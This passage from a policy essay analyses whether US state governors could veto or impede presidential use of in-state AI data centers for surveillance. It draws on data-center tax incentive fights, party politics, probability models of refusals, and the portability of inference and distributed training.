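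But many states now want to pay less. At least 28 of the 38 states with data center incentives considered bills in 2026 to end or shrink them (Plautz and Tomich, 2026, *Data Centers Used To Be A Prize. States Are Having Second Thoughts*). The examples below come from Holland & Knight; MultiState; Leddy, *States diverge on data center tax incentives*; and Skibell (2026), *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax*.

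| State | Governor's party in 2026 | What happened to the incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Democratic | No new applications until mid-2029 |
| Illinois | Democratic | Governor paused them |
| Ohio | Republican | Governor paused them for new projects |
| Nebraska | Republican | Governor ended access to one program |
| Texas | Republican | Governor promised to seek repeal |
| North Carolina | Democratic | Budget deal trimmed them |
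| Virginia | Democratic | Exemption survived |
| Kentucky | Democratic | State had expanded them in 2025 |

Governors of both parties evidently think they can annoy the industry without driving it away. Richard Stuart, a Republican state senator in Virginia, predicted that repeal "ain't going to slow this train down one iota" (Fortune, 2026). But these disputes are about electricity bills, water and lost revenue, so they show that a governor might risk upsetting data center companies, not that one would risk upsetting the president.

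A tax agreement that barred customers from tracking protesters could carry a heavy penalty if a breach ended the exemption. An operator that spends $1 billion a year on equipment in Texas saves $62.5 million in sales tax, about 20 times the largest fine in any frontier safety law. But the state would have to notice the breach, and secret computing is much harder to check than job numbers. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that officials told a July hearing they had audited only 20 of 138 exempt data centers and found six in breach of the terms, mostly for creating too few jobs.

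### Governors and the president's party

The five states with the largest data centers all had Republican governors in 2026, and several of those governors had recently helped President Trump deploy troops. In 2025 the governors of Ohio and Tennessee sent National Guard soldiers to Washington, D.C., and Greg Abbott of Texas let Trump send Texas troops to Illinois over that state's objections. The three states that sued over the call-ups all had Democratic governors.

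Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, along with Iowa and Nevada, in the November 2026 elections, according to *Map shows Democratic governors' dramatic surge amid GOP wipeout* (Gooding, 2026). Tennessee and Indiana will still have Republican governors. From January 2027, states with Democratic governors will therefore host about 53 percent of the computing capacity at the five largest sites.

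A new governor does not control the whole state government. According to PBS News' *Democrats win full control of more state governments and the Texas House* (2026), Republicans kept the Texas Senate, so a state law on AI surveillance would need votes from both parties. The Texas utility commissioners, whom Abbott appointed, serve staggered six-year terms. Georgia's new governor will have more help, because Democrats also won a 3–2 majority on the state's utility commission. According to Pantazi's *In 5 states, Republicans may lose every statewide executive race* (2026), both states elected Democratic attorneys general, who will decide when to sue the Trump administration. Suing is probably the easiest way for them to resist, since it needs no new law.

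Party loyalty only partly predicts whether a state will refuse. In December 2025 Indiana's Republican-controlled Senate voted 31 to 19 against a congressional map that Trump had demanded. Republicans also defied the White House over AI. Doug Fiefia did so in Utah, and Republicans cast most of the votes against the federal moratorium when the U.S. Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Democrats sometimes give in. MultiState reports that the threat to broadband money led Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI bills in 2026, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship.

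A governor is most likely to refuse when the president belongs to the other party. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, the new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia will be likely allies, and those of Tennessee and Indiana will be likely to object.

### Lobbyists and voters

Industry groups have increased their spending on lobbying and have often softened proposals. In North Carolina, Governor Josh Stein wanted to end all tax breaks for data centers. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned that this would signal the state was "closed for business" (Skibell 2026, *Data centers push back on North Carolina's tax plan*), and legislators then agreed only to trim the breaks. In Virginia, 21 Democrats and seven Republicans in the Senate voted to end the state's tax exemption for data centers, but House Democrats and the governor defended it.

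The coalition's main argument is economic. In a study the coalition commissioned, the accounting firm PwC credited data centers with $65.8 billion of Texas's output in 2024 and more than 103,000 jobs. Hong describes less impressive findings by Georgia Tech researchers, who estimated that when a data center opens, local employment rises about 3.5 percent and electricity prices rise about 5 percent.

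Lobbying does not always work. Pennsylvania's legislature passed a repeal of the state's data center incentives in June 2026 (Corbley, 2026, *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*). Companies also spend on elections. In 2025, Meta set up a political fund for state races, but it is hard to trace any particular law to such spending.

It is also unclear which side the companies would take. xAI welcomed the government's help in Mississippi, and the state's governor supported them both. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance. A company in Anthropic's position might welcome a state law that gave it another reason to refuse.

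A governor who refused would have some support from voters. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 65 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community. But the question was about construction. If the president called the surveillance project counterterrorism, many of the same people might want the governor not to interfere.

### Four states and one job

Suppose four states each have a data center that could do a job alone, and each state would refuse with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The president needs only one state to agree, so the job is blocked only if all four refuse, which has a probability of 0.7^4, or about 0.24. If the job instead needs all four data centers, any one refusal blocks it. The probability that all four states consent is 0.3^4, or about 0.008, so the probability that the job is blocked is about 0.99.

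The assumption of independence fails when governors belong to the same party, because they talk to the same advisers, fear the same primary voters and take cues from the same leaders. If all four always made the same choice, and refused with probability 0.7, they would block the job 70 percent of the time, however many data centers it needed. The middle column below assumes they act together half the time and independently the other half.

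| Data centers the job needs | Blocked if states act independently | Blocked if they act together half the time | Blocked if they always act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four | 24% | 47% | 70% |
| Any two | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| Any three | 92% | 81% | 70% |
| All four | 99% | 85% | 70% |

When states act together, a single state is less likely to decide differently from the rest. This makes them better at stopping a job that fits in one place, which the president could run with one state's consent, but worse at stopping a job that needs every site, which one state's refusal could block.

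When the governors come from both parties, at least one may reliably side with the president. Suppose the five largest data centers are in five different states. Tennessee and Indiana would always consent to a job, and the new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia would each refuse independently with probability 0.7. A job that fits in any one of the data centers would always go ahead. The states would block a job that needs three of them 34 percent of the time, and a job that needs all five 97 percent of the time.

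Even these figures are too high, because 0.7 covers only the governor's willingness. The governor also has to learn of the job in time, and the state's order has to stay in force during the lawsuit. Guessing 30 percent for the first and 20 percent for the second gives each state about a 4 percent chance of an effective refusal. If a job needed four such states, the chance that at least one would stop it would be only about 16 percent.

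### Work that can move

Running a trained model is the easiest work to move to another state. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in less than three minutes. Copying the records to be searched may take longer, since a petabyte of phone and bank data would take about 22 hours on the same connection. That delay could matter if the march is two days away, but not if it is ten days away.

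A project refused by one state could usually find computing capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI says the 99 data centers it tracks use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, which leaves roughly 3 to 6 gigawatts unused. Operators need some of that slack for maintenance, but a surveillance project the size of the El Capitan supercomputer would need only 30 megawatts, and the president could use the Defense Production Act to put it ahead of other customers. Much of this capacity is outside the leading AI companies, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

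Classified work can run only in facilities the government has approved for it, and approving a new one takes time. A state that hosted one of the few approved sites would have more influence than its share of the country's chips suggests, though a president who expected a state to refuse could get several sites approved in advance.

Replacing a large part of the civil service would need far more computing, but even that might fit in friendly states. If replacing each of a million officials took one chip as powerful as an Nvidia H100, the total would be about the size of Stargate Abilene. If Texas, Ohio and Georgia all refused, the two largest sites in Tennessee and Indiana would still have the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s, more than twice the number needed, if the president could displace their other customers. The work is also easy to divide, because thousands of separate copies of a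 model can run in different buildings, so states could stop it only by withholding most of the country's suitable capacity.

### Training that needs a very large site

Training is harder to move because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Even so, many existing sites could handle a run as large as the largest on public record. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest estimated run at just over 100 megawatts, while the average site that Epoch AI tracks has about 159 megawatts.

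Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, Colossus 2 could repeat that run in about ten days, and a site with 200,000 H100-equivalents could do it in about ten weeks. Epoch AI's estimates and projections suggest that about 17 American sites in ten states have reached roughly that size.

The newest runs are probably larger, because training compute has grown about fivefold a year and companies often keep the details secret. According to Epoch AI, the largest run could need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2027 if the trend continues. No single site has that many today. Epoch projects that Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana and a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will each have more than 3 million by early 2028.

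Ownership further limits where a developer can move a training run. Meta could not simply move a run from Hyperion in Louisiana to a competitor's campus in Iowa, so Louisiana might briefly have something close to a veto over Meta's largest model. That would help a state worried about a reckless developer more than one worried about an abusive president, who could use an existing model to spy on protesters. Even training a new model for that purpose might not require a giant site. According to Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data center at the end of 2025 could do more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month.

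### Training across state lines

Companies can also divide one training run among several sites. Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data center (Transformer, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*). Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, so they can work as one system (GeekWire).

Either Wisconsin or Georgia could stop a training run that needs both Fairwater sites. But engineers are working to make distributed training tolerate the loss of a site. In Google's DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. This works over ordinary network connections. A newer version can continue when some of the hardware fails, according to *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026). It could presumably also continue, more slowly, if a governor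 cut the power to one site.

Spreading a training run over more states can make it easier to block if the software needs every site, or harder if the run can continue without one. Operators have good commercial reasons to build software that can tolerate losing a site, since power failures are far more common than refusals by governors.

Very large distributed training runs look feasible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, though Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. It thinks training over the public internet on many people's machines is technically possible but probably won't gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

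### Moving abroad

Other countries have less room for large data centers. Fifteen of the world's 20 largest markets for hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that cloud companies run, are in the United States, according to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*. But foreign sites are growing. Epoch AI projected that a data center in Johor, Malaysia, would reach the computing power of 490,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2026, and it expects OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates to reach the equivalent of 2 million by early 2028.

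A foreign host would usually be a worse partner for a president than a reluctant governor. The Supremacy Clause does not bind foreign governments, so no American judge could order the UAE to let the work continue. A foreign government might also want to know what an American agency was doing with Americans' bank records. Kevin Frazier's *States shouldn't reap AI benefits without bearing costs* (Washington Examiner, 2026) adds that foreign sites are vulnerable in wartime, noting that a data center was among the first targets in the war with Iran. He thinks this gives American states a duty to host data centers, and he wants courts to stop them from opting out.

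Private companies have more freedom to go abroad. If American states made large training runs too difficult, a developer might train in Malaysia or the UAE, subject to American export controls. The data center would then be outside the control of both the states and the federal government.

### Turning alternative keys into joint ones

A state's refusal would matter much more if it applied wherever the job might run. A statute modeled on Nevada's veto could achieve this if it also barred the agency from running a rejected job anywhere else during the review. The president could not then get around Ohio's refusal by moving the work to Tennessee. Each objecting state would share control over whether the job ran, which would create risks of delay and of states withholding consent to extract concessions.

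States could do part of this themselves through an interstate compact or matching laws. Each member could forbid its data centers from accepting a job that another member had rejected. But a president could still use data centers in any state that had not joined, so the agreement would need to cover nearly all suitable sites. Even if the five states with the most sites in Epoch AI's data joined, 62 of the 99 sites would remain outside the agreement, most of them in other states.

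A state may find it easier to bind OpenAI than every data center it uses. OpenAI rents computing mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so an order to one data center would affect only part of its supply. A California court order against OpenAI could cover all of it. That would come close to giving the state a veto over private computing jobs, though federal immunity would still be an obstacle for federal ones.

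The chip-level locks that Sastry and colleagues describe would avoid the problem of location, because a job would need the same signatures wherever it ran. But the locks would have to cover nearly all the chips powerful enough for the job. Otherwise, a president could run a small surveillance project on older, unlocked chips, even if the largest training runs needed the states' consent.
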